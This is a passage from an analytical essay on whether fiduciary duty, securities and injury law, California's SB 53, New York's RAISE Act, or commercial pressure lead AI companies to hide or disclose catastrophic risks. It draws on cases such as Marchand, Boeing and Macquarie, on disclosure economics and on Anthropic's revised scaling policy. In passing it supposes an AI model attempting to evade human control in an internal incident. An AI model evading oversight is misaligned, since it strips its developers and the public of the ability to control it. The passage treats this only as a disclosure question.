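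The same statute lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%. A 3% minimum would have barred Shlensky, who owned two shares, and at a company worth $1 trillion it would require plaintiffs to own $30 billion of stock.

In the UK, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 tells directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Directors must have "regard to" other interests, such as those of employees and the environment, but shareholders still come first. English courts are reluctant to interfere. When the environmental group ClientEarth sued over how Shell's directors were handling climate change, the courts treated the question as "essentially a commercial decision". Like McRitchie's suit against Meta, ClientEarth's suit sought to make a board do more for the outside world,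 and it failed.

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes the codes of Australia, Ireland and South Africa as shareholder-first. These codes don't mention employees or the public, but they don't forbid directors to consider them. Irish courts ask mainly whether directors honestly believed they were serving the company, while Australian courts apply a more objective test, but a shareholder would find it hard to challenge directors' decisions in either country. An Irish court would examine a decision more closely if a director had kept important information from the rest of the board. That could affect an executive who hid a bad safety audit from colleagues, but not a board that made the audit public.

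### Freedom to warn is also freedom to stay silent

The business judgment rule removes one obstacle to issuing a warning, but it gives directors no reason to issue one, because it also protects them if they say nothing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) points out that the court in *Simeone* treated "choosing to speak (or not speak)" on public policy issues as a matter of business judgment. If the directors in the virus example had decided that their tests were too uncertain to publish, a shareholder who wanted more candour would have had just as much trouble suing them, provided no other law required disclosure.

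Directors also have to know that the law leaves them free to warn. Stout thought non-experts often assume that the law requires companies to maximise profit, and many directors are not lawyers. There is some evidence that experienced directors believe this too. Jacob Rose's *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007) describes an experiment in which directors recognised the ethical and social drawbacks of their decisions, but sometimes put legal defensibility ahead of their own ethics. They believed that company law required them to take whatever lawful course would maximise shareholder value. Rose concluded that more ethics training would do little to change many of these decisions.

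The experiment was small and is now almost twenty years old, and the directors were responding to invented cases. There appears to be no survey of what directors of the leading AI companies think the law requires. Even a good survey would have trouble separating sincere belief from excuses, because a director who would rather not publish bad news has a motive to say that the law prevents her from doing so.

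Legal advice can make a board more timid than the law requires. At the Saturday meeting in 1980, a lawyer whom Van Gorkom had hired the day before told Trans Union's directors that shareholders might sue them if they turned down Pritzker's offer. They accepted it, and shareholders sued them for accepting. An AI company's lawyer could truthfully tell its board that shareholders might sue over a safety warning, since almost anyone with a few shares can file a suit in Delaware. A nervous board might then drop the warning without asking how often such suits succeed.

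## The view that the law punishes concealment

Some lawyers conclude that an AI company runs a larger legal risk by hiding a serious danger than by admitting it. Shareholders might sue over a safety warning, but they also sue over concealment, and those suits have cost companies and their insurers hundreds of millions of dollars. In these lawyers' view, company law requires directors to find out about the danger, securities law limits what the company can hide from investors, and injury law and new state statutes limit what it can hide from everyone else.

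### The duty to find out

The oversight duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to resolve charges that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders wanted its directors to repay the loss. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they learn of lawbreaking. He also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case. The shareholders would have to show that the directors had set up no reporting system, or had set one up and then consciously ignored it.

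Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court held that this duty is part of the duty of loyalty. As Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* points out, the usual charter exemption from damages therefore doesn't protect directors who, in bad faith, fail to oversee the company.

The duty looked weak until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), in which a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after its ice cream caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. According to the shareholder's allegations, inspectors had seen condensation dripping into cartons in 2009, and tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes don't mention the problem until February 2015, after a recall had begun. The only food safety news the directors heard in 2014 was that an outside sanitation audit "went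 well". Blue Bell shut down all its plants, laid off over a third of its workers and had to raise money on terms that diluted its shareholders.

The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. Boards can design their own reporting systems, Strine wrote, but they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try". The directors argued that government inspectors visited regularly and that employees had safety manuals. The court rejected this argument because the inspectors' findings went to managers and not to the board.

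Zurn (2021) applied the same reasoning in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, which concerned two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. According to the complaint, Boeing's own analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but nobody told the board. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The directors' first call after the first crash was optional, and in February 2019, weeks before the second crash, they formally decided to delay any investigation.

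Boeing's public statements hurt the directors' case. David Calhoun, one of the directors, claimed the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. Zurn treated these claims as knowingly false, and as evidence that Calhoun knew what the board should have been doing. If an AI company's directors boasted of safety reviews that never took place, they could give a shareholder the same kind of evidence.

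The parties settled two months after the ruling, for $237.5 million. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes the other terms, including a board committee on aerospace safety, regular reports to it, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a chair who was not also the chief executive. The money went to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead because the suit was about the company's losses.

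### Whether AI risk is mission critical

Although neither court meant its list of failings as a checklist, a cautious AI board would make a committee responsible for catastrophic risk, discuss that risk on a fixed schedule, and require managers to report bad test results as well as good ones. Few companies describe such arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers. On board-level oversight of risk, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. These scores are only a rough guide to practice, since a board may do more than its company's policy describes. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue that state law should require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors with expertise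 in AI safety.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026. Stanford Law School considers the safety of AI systems that improve themselves "a plausible candidate" for mission-critical status at companies that depend on them. It thinks the oversight duty would also apply to senior officers, because a 2023 decision about McDonald's held that officers must report red flags within their own areas.

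The main obstacle is that Delaware courts distinguish breaking the law from taking business risks. In 2020, hackers got into thousands of organisations' networks through SolarWinds software updates. Shareholders brought an oversight claim against SolarWinds' directors, but the courts dismissed it because the complaint didn't show bad faith. Boeing and Blue Bell had safety regulators to answer to, whereas SolarWinds' cybersecurity looked more like a business risk. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, argues that non-binding industry standards could be enough to make a risk critical, but it supports this by citing the SolarWinds case, which the shareholders lost.

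In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user. Gadinis (2026) argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that a verdict like this creates legal exposure that a board can't dismiss as ordinary business risk, so users' safety becomes mission critical. California now has a statute on catastrophic risk, which would support the argument more directly.

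### A board can listen and still say nothing

Once directors have a working reporting system, courts give them wide latitude in how they respond to the information it produces. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the full board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders had searched the resulting reports for ignored warnings, but the judge thought the reports mostly showed that the system was working, and she wrote that not everything in them could count as a red flag.

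*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, contrasts this with a 2025 case against the directors of Regions Bank. The board allegedly delayed ending an illegal practice for a year and a half so that the bank could find a way to replace the revenue, and the court let the claim go ahead. Directors face a much greater risk of liability if they knowingly let lawbreaking continue than if they handle a hazard badly.

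The oversight duty also does not require directors to tell the public about risks. Directors have probably met it if they read a report that their model can help a beginner make a virus, question the testers and then decide to keep the result confidential. Gadinis writes that the duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions". Boeing's directors faced liability for failing to oversee safety, but the ruling did not require them to warn passengers.

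Still, the duty makes it riskier for a board to stay ignorant on purpose, and it creates records. Shareholders in both *Marchand* and the first Boeing case built their complaints on internal documents that they had demanded before suing. Some of the strongest evidence against Boeing's directors came from their own emails. Building such complaints may now be harder, because since 2025 Delaware law has mostly limited these demands to formal records such as minutes and board presentations.

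### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law gets closer to requiring candour, because it governs what a company tells the people who buy its shares. It deals with material facts, those that a reasonable investor would probably think important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had three times denied being in merger talks while the talks were going on. The merger was still uncertain, and the Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company.

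The $500 billion AI company in the earlier example has a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy it, so the expected loss to shareholders is $10 billion. That is the same as the expected loss from a 50% chance of losing $20 billion in contracts, which most investors would want to hear about. If the chance of the accident were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $50 million, or 0.01% of the company's value. A judge might well call that immaterial, although the expected harm to society would still be $500 million.

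A reasonable investor could care a great deal about a small chance of losing everything, and *Basic* doesn't require judges to multiply an event's probability by its magnitude. A dangerous test result may also be material for more ordinary reasons. If a model's ability to help make a virus is likely to delay its launch by six months or provoke a government ban, investors would want to know, even if they thought a pandemic very unlikely.

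A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court heard a case about a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule sharply limiting sulphur in shipping fuel, and the company's public filings didn't discuss it. When the company later reported a fall in its storage business, its shares dropped about 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud.

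The Court ruled unanimously that this rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure silence. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. Similarly, an AI company that has never discussed its virus tests is merely silent. It would be telling a half-truth if it announced that its model "passed our biological safety review" and left out that the reviewers were split and alarmed.

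*Macquarie* matters less when a company first sells shares to the public, because the company's registration statement must cover certain subjects. Item 105, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky and to explain how each one affects them. It discourages warnings that could apply to any business. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the rules required, so a company can be liable for silence alone.

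Investors who sue under Section 11 don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen, generally measured from the offering price. Investors have at most three years from the offering to sue, so Anthropic and its directors could be sued until about November 2029. OpenAI's confidential draft creates no such liability until the company completes the registration process and sells shares.

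An unlisted company doesn't have to publish risk factors. The fraud rules still apply when it sells shares privately, but what it tells investors often stays confidential.

### Describing a real event as a possibility

A company that publishes risk factors can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In March 2018, Google found that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. According to a shareholder complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosure would draw regulators' attention, and senior executives decided to keep quiet. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that privacy failures could harm the business, and it said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw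 in October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that investors could sue over Alphabet's quarterly reports, even though Google had fixed the flaw. The court said a risk factor can mislead readers if it describes events only as possibilities when some have already happened. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

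Under the decision, an AI developer may mislead investors by saying that its models "could attempt to evade human control" if a model has already done so in a serious internal incident, provided the incident is material. Laboratory tests are a harder case, because developers often set them up to provoke bad behaviour, and a company could argue that nothing has yet gone wrong in the real world.

Vaguer statements are legally safer for the company. In a case Gadinis describes, the judge allowed a claim over the statement that cars from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business, kept the "human out of the loop", because remote operators were stepping in every four or five miles. Tesla's boast of "absurdly safe" cars was too vague for investors to sue over. Calling a claim an opinion doesn't always protect a company, however. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Omnicare*, "we believe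 our model is safe" can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis for that belief.

All these rules protect investors. If a concealed danger kills a thousand people who own no shares, their families have no claim under these rules, but a fund that lost money when the news came out may have one. A company can also satisfy Item 105 by describing a catastrophe as a threat to its revenue. The disclosures to investors are public, though, so anyone can read them.

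### Warning the people at risk

Injury law protects people whether or not they own shares. In most US states, the maker of a product must give reasonable warnings about dangers it knows of or should foresee, if a warning would reduce the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, write that a company can't defend itself simply by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs did without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards can similarly help a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

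A frank warning can be used as evidence against a company, but failing to warn can itself be grounds for a lawsuit. A developer whose tests had shown that its chatbot encouraged delusions would have trouble explaining to a jury why it had not told users.

Catastrophic risks fit this law less well. The person suing usually has to show that a warning would have prevented the injury. A warning to users can protect someone who might rely on bad medical advice, but not a stranger killed by a virus that a user made deliberately. That user might even learn from the warning what the model can do.

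A company might instead have to warn the authorities. Gadinis recounts that in June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. Its safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat and deactivated the account. The user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Seven lawsuits followed, which could help establish when an AI company must report a dangerous user. But a duty to report one person's threats would be much narrower than a duty to tell the public that a whole class of models is dangerous.

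### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk directly. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with heavier requirements for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a listed danger, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

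SB 53 forbids these developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. A company can break this rule even if nobody has bought shares or suffered an injury. For example, it could do so if its testers had concluded that a model gave real help with biological weapons and its spokesman told a newspaper that the model posed no such danger. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely and reasonably believes its models are safe may say so.

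The larger developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and the state's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports.

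The statute also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. The protection doesn't extend to most other employees or to reports made to journalists.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. In the example of the $10 billion warning, a company could save 10,000 times the maximum fine by lying once. But Delaware directors are not allowed to break the law even when the gain would exceed the fine. Stanford Law School argues that SB 53 therefore also strengthens claims that directors failed in their oversight. Under SB 53, a board that learns the company is misleading the public about catastrophic risk has evidence of lawbreaking,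 much as the Regions Bank directors did, though a violation would not by itself prove bad faith.

In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework promised for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Even if the complaint were right, it would mainly show that OpenAI had broken a published promise. A law that holds companies to their frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

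### New York's law and the outside audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody could have violated it by December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It covers developers of a similar size and requires them to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. The state attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports.

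Under both statutes, outsiders depend heavily on the company's own account of its models. Outside audits could reduce that dependence. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

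The commitments are voluntary, and the announced deadlines are for hiring auditors and setting standards, not for publishing what the auditors find. Unless the standards add a duty to publish, the public might learn only that an audit took place. A confidential audit could still make concealment more dangerous for the company. Once an auditor has described a serious risk in writing, directors can hardly claim they didn't know about it, and an attorney general who suspects a false statement could ask for the document.

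## The view that money, not law, keeps companies quiet

Some economists and lawyers think AI companies stay quiet about risk because of commercial pressure rather than directors' legal duties. An AI company needs investors to pay for its next data centre and cloud suppliers to rent it computers. Its engineers could soon leave for a rival, and its customers can quickly switch models. All of these people can punish a company for bad news without going to court. If that is why companies stay quiet, even a company with no outside shareholders would face much the same pressure.

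### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Hart and Zingales (2017), gives the best-known account of how a company loses its good intentions. They call this process amoral drift, and in their original version it happens through takeovers.

In their example, a company can make $100 of profit without polluting, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to strangers. Not polluting is better for society, which gains $100 instead of $90. Suppose most shareholders care about strangers' losses at least five-sixths as much as their own money, and so would vote not to pollute. Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share, plans to pollute, and announces that anyone who refuses will have to sell later at $110.

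A small shareholder knows that her choice almost certainly won't decide the outcome. If the bid succeeds, selling now gets her $120 instead of $110. If it fails, she keeps the $120 and can buy back in at $100. So she sells, everyone else reasons the same way, and the bidder makes $30 from a takeover that most of them would have voted down. Nobody has a reason to buy a polluting company and clean it up, because even a rich environmentalist would have to pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. A board that expects this and wants to keep its job will choose to pollute before a bidder appears.

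The same logic would apply to a company whose warnings cost it money, if a bidder could buy it and make more by keeping quiet. But Hart and Zingales concede that such takeovers mostly no longer happen in the United States. Delaware law now makes it very hard to force out holdouts at a much lower price, and poison pills effectively require a bidder to win a vote first. At Meta, a hostile bid could not succeed because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

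Hart and Zingales think some amoral drift may survive because boards, and perhaps fund managers, misunderstand the board's duty. Their example is Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold as chief executive of the drug company Turing and said Delaware law required him to maximise his shareholders' returns. They think he could easily have refused to raise the price by pointing to the harm to the company's reputation. This weakens the argument that amoral drift shows the law is not to blame, because with takeovers mostly gone, the main cause left in the original theory is a mistake about the law.

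Hart and Zingales's shorter passage on competition fits AI better. In their example, two companies sell the same product, and one has already adopted a cheaper, dirty method. If the other stays clean, it loses the market and the damage happens anyway, perhaps on a larger scale. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to "do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway".

### Employees and suppliers who own shares

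*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for the wrong threat when they tried to protect their boards from profit-minded shareholders, who might sue, campaign or vote directors out. A young, unlisted AI company has few such shareholders. Its engineers and cloud suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", hold the real power over it. The company pays both partly in shares because it can't afford to pay them entirely in cash.

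Employees and suppliers ordinarily make a company more cautious, since they want it to survive and pay its bills, but owning shares gives them a reason to accept more risk. A risky release could make an engineer with shares rich, and if it goes wrong she can find another job quickly. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $2.8 million. Suppliers can own shares too, and Google and Amazon, which both supply Anthropic, have invested heavily in it. Unlike a pension fund that owns shares, employees and suppliers can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

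The chapter relies mainly on the failed attempt to fire Altman, and it presents its account of events inside OpenAI as speculation. Even if that account is right, employees who would fight to save their chief executive might not fight to suppress a safety report, and some might push to release it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Amodei is not neutral, since he is describing his own strategy, but scarce researchers who care about candour can presumably demand it, just as they can demand shares.

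The chapter describes several remedies that change who gains from risk. A company could award employees more shares if it meets safety goals and avoids accidents. It could issue debt that it need not repay as long as it keeps its social promises, or debt that turns into shares if it abandons them, diluting the existing owners. The chapter also notes problems with each remedy. Safety is hard to measure, an engineer whose shares vest in three years won't worry about a danger twenty years off, and few investors want to buy such debt.

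Safety-linked pay could also make companies less candid. If everyone's bonus shrinks when an accident becomes known, everyone has a reason not to call it an accident. The scheme would have to reward people for reporting problems as well as for avoiding them. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the matter to private arrangements.

### What silence reveals

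Economists also have reason to expect candour without any law, because silence looks suspicious. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100, 60 or 20 to buyers who know its risks. The seller knows which it is and can prove it for free. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose three sellers have products worth 100, 60 and 20, and each can prove its product's quality. If all three stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 60. The seller with the best product would therefore prove its quality and get 100. Buyers would then know that any silent seller's product was worth 60 or 20, and would pay 40 for it, so the middle seller would prove its quality too. Only the seller with the worst product would stay silent, and buyers would know that its product was worth 20. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981.

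In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed that it breaks down when disclosure costs something. Suppose it costs 30.

| Value once buyers know the risk | Income if the seller discloses | Income if the seller stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 40 | Disclose |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | Stay silent |
| 20 | −10 | 40 | Stay silent |

The middle seller now does better by staying silent, like the worst seller. Buyers pay the right price on average, 40 for a product worth either 60 or 20. But they can't tell a moderately risky product from a dangerous one, and neither can a regulator who relies on what sellers publish.

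The result also depends on how buyers interpret silence. If they assumed the worst about every silent seller and paid only 20, the middle seller would rather disclose and keep 30. A suspicious public can therefore get more candour than a trusting one, even when disclosure costs the same. A modest penalty could have the same effect. If silence carried an expected fine of slightly more than 10, the middle seller would disclose, and buyers could identify the worst seller by its silence.

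In 1985, Ronald Dye added another explanation for silence, which is that the seller may have nothing to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of all sellers have never tested their product. Buyers can't distinguish an untested product, worth 60 on average, from one that its seller tested and found to be worth 20, the worst result. They will pay 50 for either, so the seller with the worst result gets more than its product is worth by staying silent. In the same way, AI developers that hardly test their models make it harder to detect any that test thoroughly and hide the results.

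All these versions assume that buyers care about the risk, which is doubtful for catastrophes. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts cares a lot about whether the model invents cases, but a small chance that somebody else will use it to start a pandemic barely affects what it is worth to the firm. Suppose the three products are worth 100, 98 and 96 to buyers, with values this close because nearly all the harm would fall on strangers. A disclosure cost of 5 is then enough to keep all three sellers quiet. Even the seller of the best product would be left with 95 after disclosing, which is less than the 96 buyers would pay for a product they knew to be the worst.

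A sole owner who wanted to make as much money as possible would make the same choices, as in the example of the $500 billion company.

### The political cost of speaking

An AI company that discloses risks can lose sales and face lawsuits, which makes shareholders wary of warnings. Publishing a test can also reveal information to rivals, and disclosure risks angering the government.

Anthropic warned investors of this risk in its prospectus, according to Stanciuc. It said that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures". The company might face investigations, or enforcement that similar rivals escape, and the government might treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. The filing also listed current disputes, including a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain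 risk and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It didn't name President Trump, who had attacked Amodei online in September as a "perfect little angel".

A government can withhold contracts from a nonprofit as easily as from a listed company, so this cost has little to do with duties to shareholders. But the filing gives little idea of what publishing one worrying test result would cost, because it groups warnings about danger with lobbying for regulation and executives' remarks, and lobbying may well cause more trouble than test results do. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to keep speaking out, so the cost has not been high enough to silence it.

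### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition had a more visible effect on what Anthropic promised. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules about which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

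Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that May, still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, even with interim measures, the company would delete it and "pause training" of any equally capable model until the stronger security was ready.

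A footnote already made an exception for competition. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act.

Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

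Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The policy doesn't require a delay in a close race against less careful rivals, which is probably the most likely situation.

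Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem, meaning that no company can fix the danger alone and each is worse off for trying. If one developer paused while others carried on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also complained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It said it could have made the later requirements easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

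Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes blunter explanations from an executive, who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member, who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Hart and Zingales's clean company with a dirty rival faces almost exactly this dilemma. Anthropic's stated reasons concern competitors, governments and the limits of testing, not its directors' duties to shareholders, though a company would be unlikely to state that motive publicly.

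The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. The old footnote is a partial defence, because Anthropic had never promised to hold its standards whatever rivals did. But the footnote applied only when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic dropped the general promise before it claimed that this had happened.

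The episode is good evidence that voluntary commitments weaken under competition, but not that Anthropic concealed a danger. The company published both versions and explained the change, and the new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must admit when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if its contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports (Anthropic, 2026).

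The change may even have made it easier for the company to be candid. Under the old policy, a bad test result could force the company to stop training, so shareholders had a reason to hope for an ambiguous one. Under the new policy, the same result might lead only to a frank page in a risk report. The drawback is that the company now promises to do less about the dangers it discloses.

Nine months later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause was narrower than the one in the old policy because it covered releases and not development. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the pause came within weeks of the stock market listing, when a company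 that cared only about its share price would have been especially reluctant to hold back products. Mowshowitz (2026) finds the company frustrating, but he credits it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with bold stands, some at substantial cost.

### Telling duty and money apart

Commercial pressure can sway a company even when fiduciary duty to shareholders plays little part. Anthropic was an unlisted public benefit corporation when it gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI's board had a duty to a charitable purpose when it agreed to bring Altman back. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, but he still has to compete for engineers and customers. These cases don't rule out that fiduciary duty adds to the pressure at an ordinary company, where a nervous board feels both.

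Ideally, a researcher would change one of the two while the other stayed the same.

| What changes | If the duty keeps companies quiet | If money keeps companies quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A company becomes a public benefit corporation, with the same rivals and investors | It becomes franker | Little changes |
| A rival overtakes it, and its legal form stays the same | Little changes | It becomes quieter |
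| A founder buys out every other shareholder | It can become franker | It stays quiet while the race lasts |
| A public benefit corporation lists its shares | Little changes | It probably becomes quieter |

Comparing companies won't show much about whether legal form affects how openly they discuss risk. There are only a few leading developers, and founders who worry about catastrophe are more likely to choose an unusual legal form. If Anthropic is franker than Meta, its founders' beliefs may be the reason.

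Following one company over time is a better test, and Anthropic's listing allows this. The company was a public benefit corporation both before and after the listing, but it now has a share price that reacts to bad news every day. If its risk reports become vaguer over the next year or two while its models become more dangerous, money would be the better explanation. The two versions of amoral drift differ on how much a listing should matter. Hart and Zingales expect listed companies to care less about outsiders than private ones do, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that AI companies will drift while still private, which would leave less for a listing to change. A listing also complicates the test by exposing a company to new lawsuits over what it tells investors, which could make its reports either fuller or more guarded.

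Internal documents would be more direct evidence. A memo telling staff to hold a warning until after a funding round would suggest a financial motive. If lawyers had advised directors not to publish a finding because it would cost the company money, that would suggest the duty to shareholders was the cause, or at least the belief that it forbids disclosure. If money turns out to be the problem, legislators would do better to keep the duty as it is and require every developer to disclose the same facts, so that none loses customers by disclosing first.

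Neither explanation fits a company that voluntarily publishes alarming findings about its own models. In the disclosure model, only sellers with good news pay to disclose it. Anthropic has published bad news about its products while raising money and while preparing to go public, so either its leaders care about something besides money, or the warnings bring in more money than they cost.

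## The view that AI companies gain by warning

Many critics of the industry think Anthropic publishes bad news about its own models because frightening people is good for business. On this view, AI companies exaggerate catastrophic risk rather than hide it.

A company exaggerates a risk only if it claims more danger than it believes exists, so critics can't prove exaggeration just by showing that a company gains from its warnings. Burglar alarm makers profit from warnings about burglary, and some of their customers do get burgled. Critics would also have to show that executives privately think the danger is smaller than they say, which is as hard to prove as the charge that they are concealing a danger.

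### How a warning could pay

In the simplest version of this view, warnings work as advertising, because an investor who hears that a model could help design a virus may conclude that it could also help design a drug. Altman paired danger with profit in 2015, when he said AI would most likely end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*.

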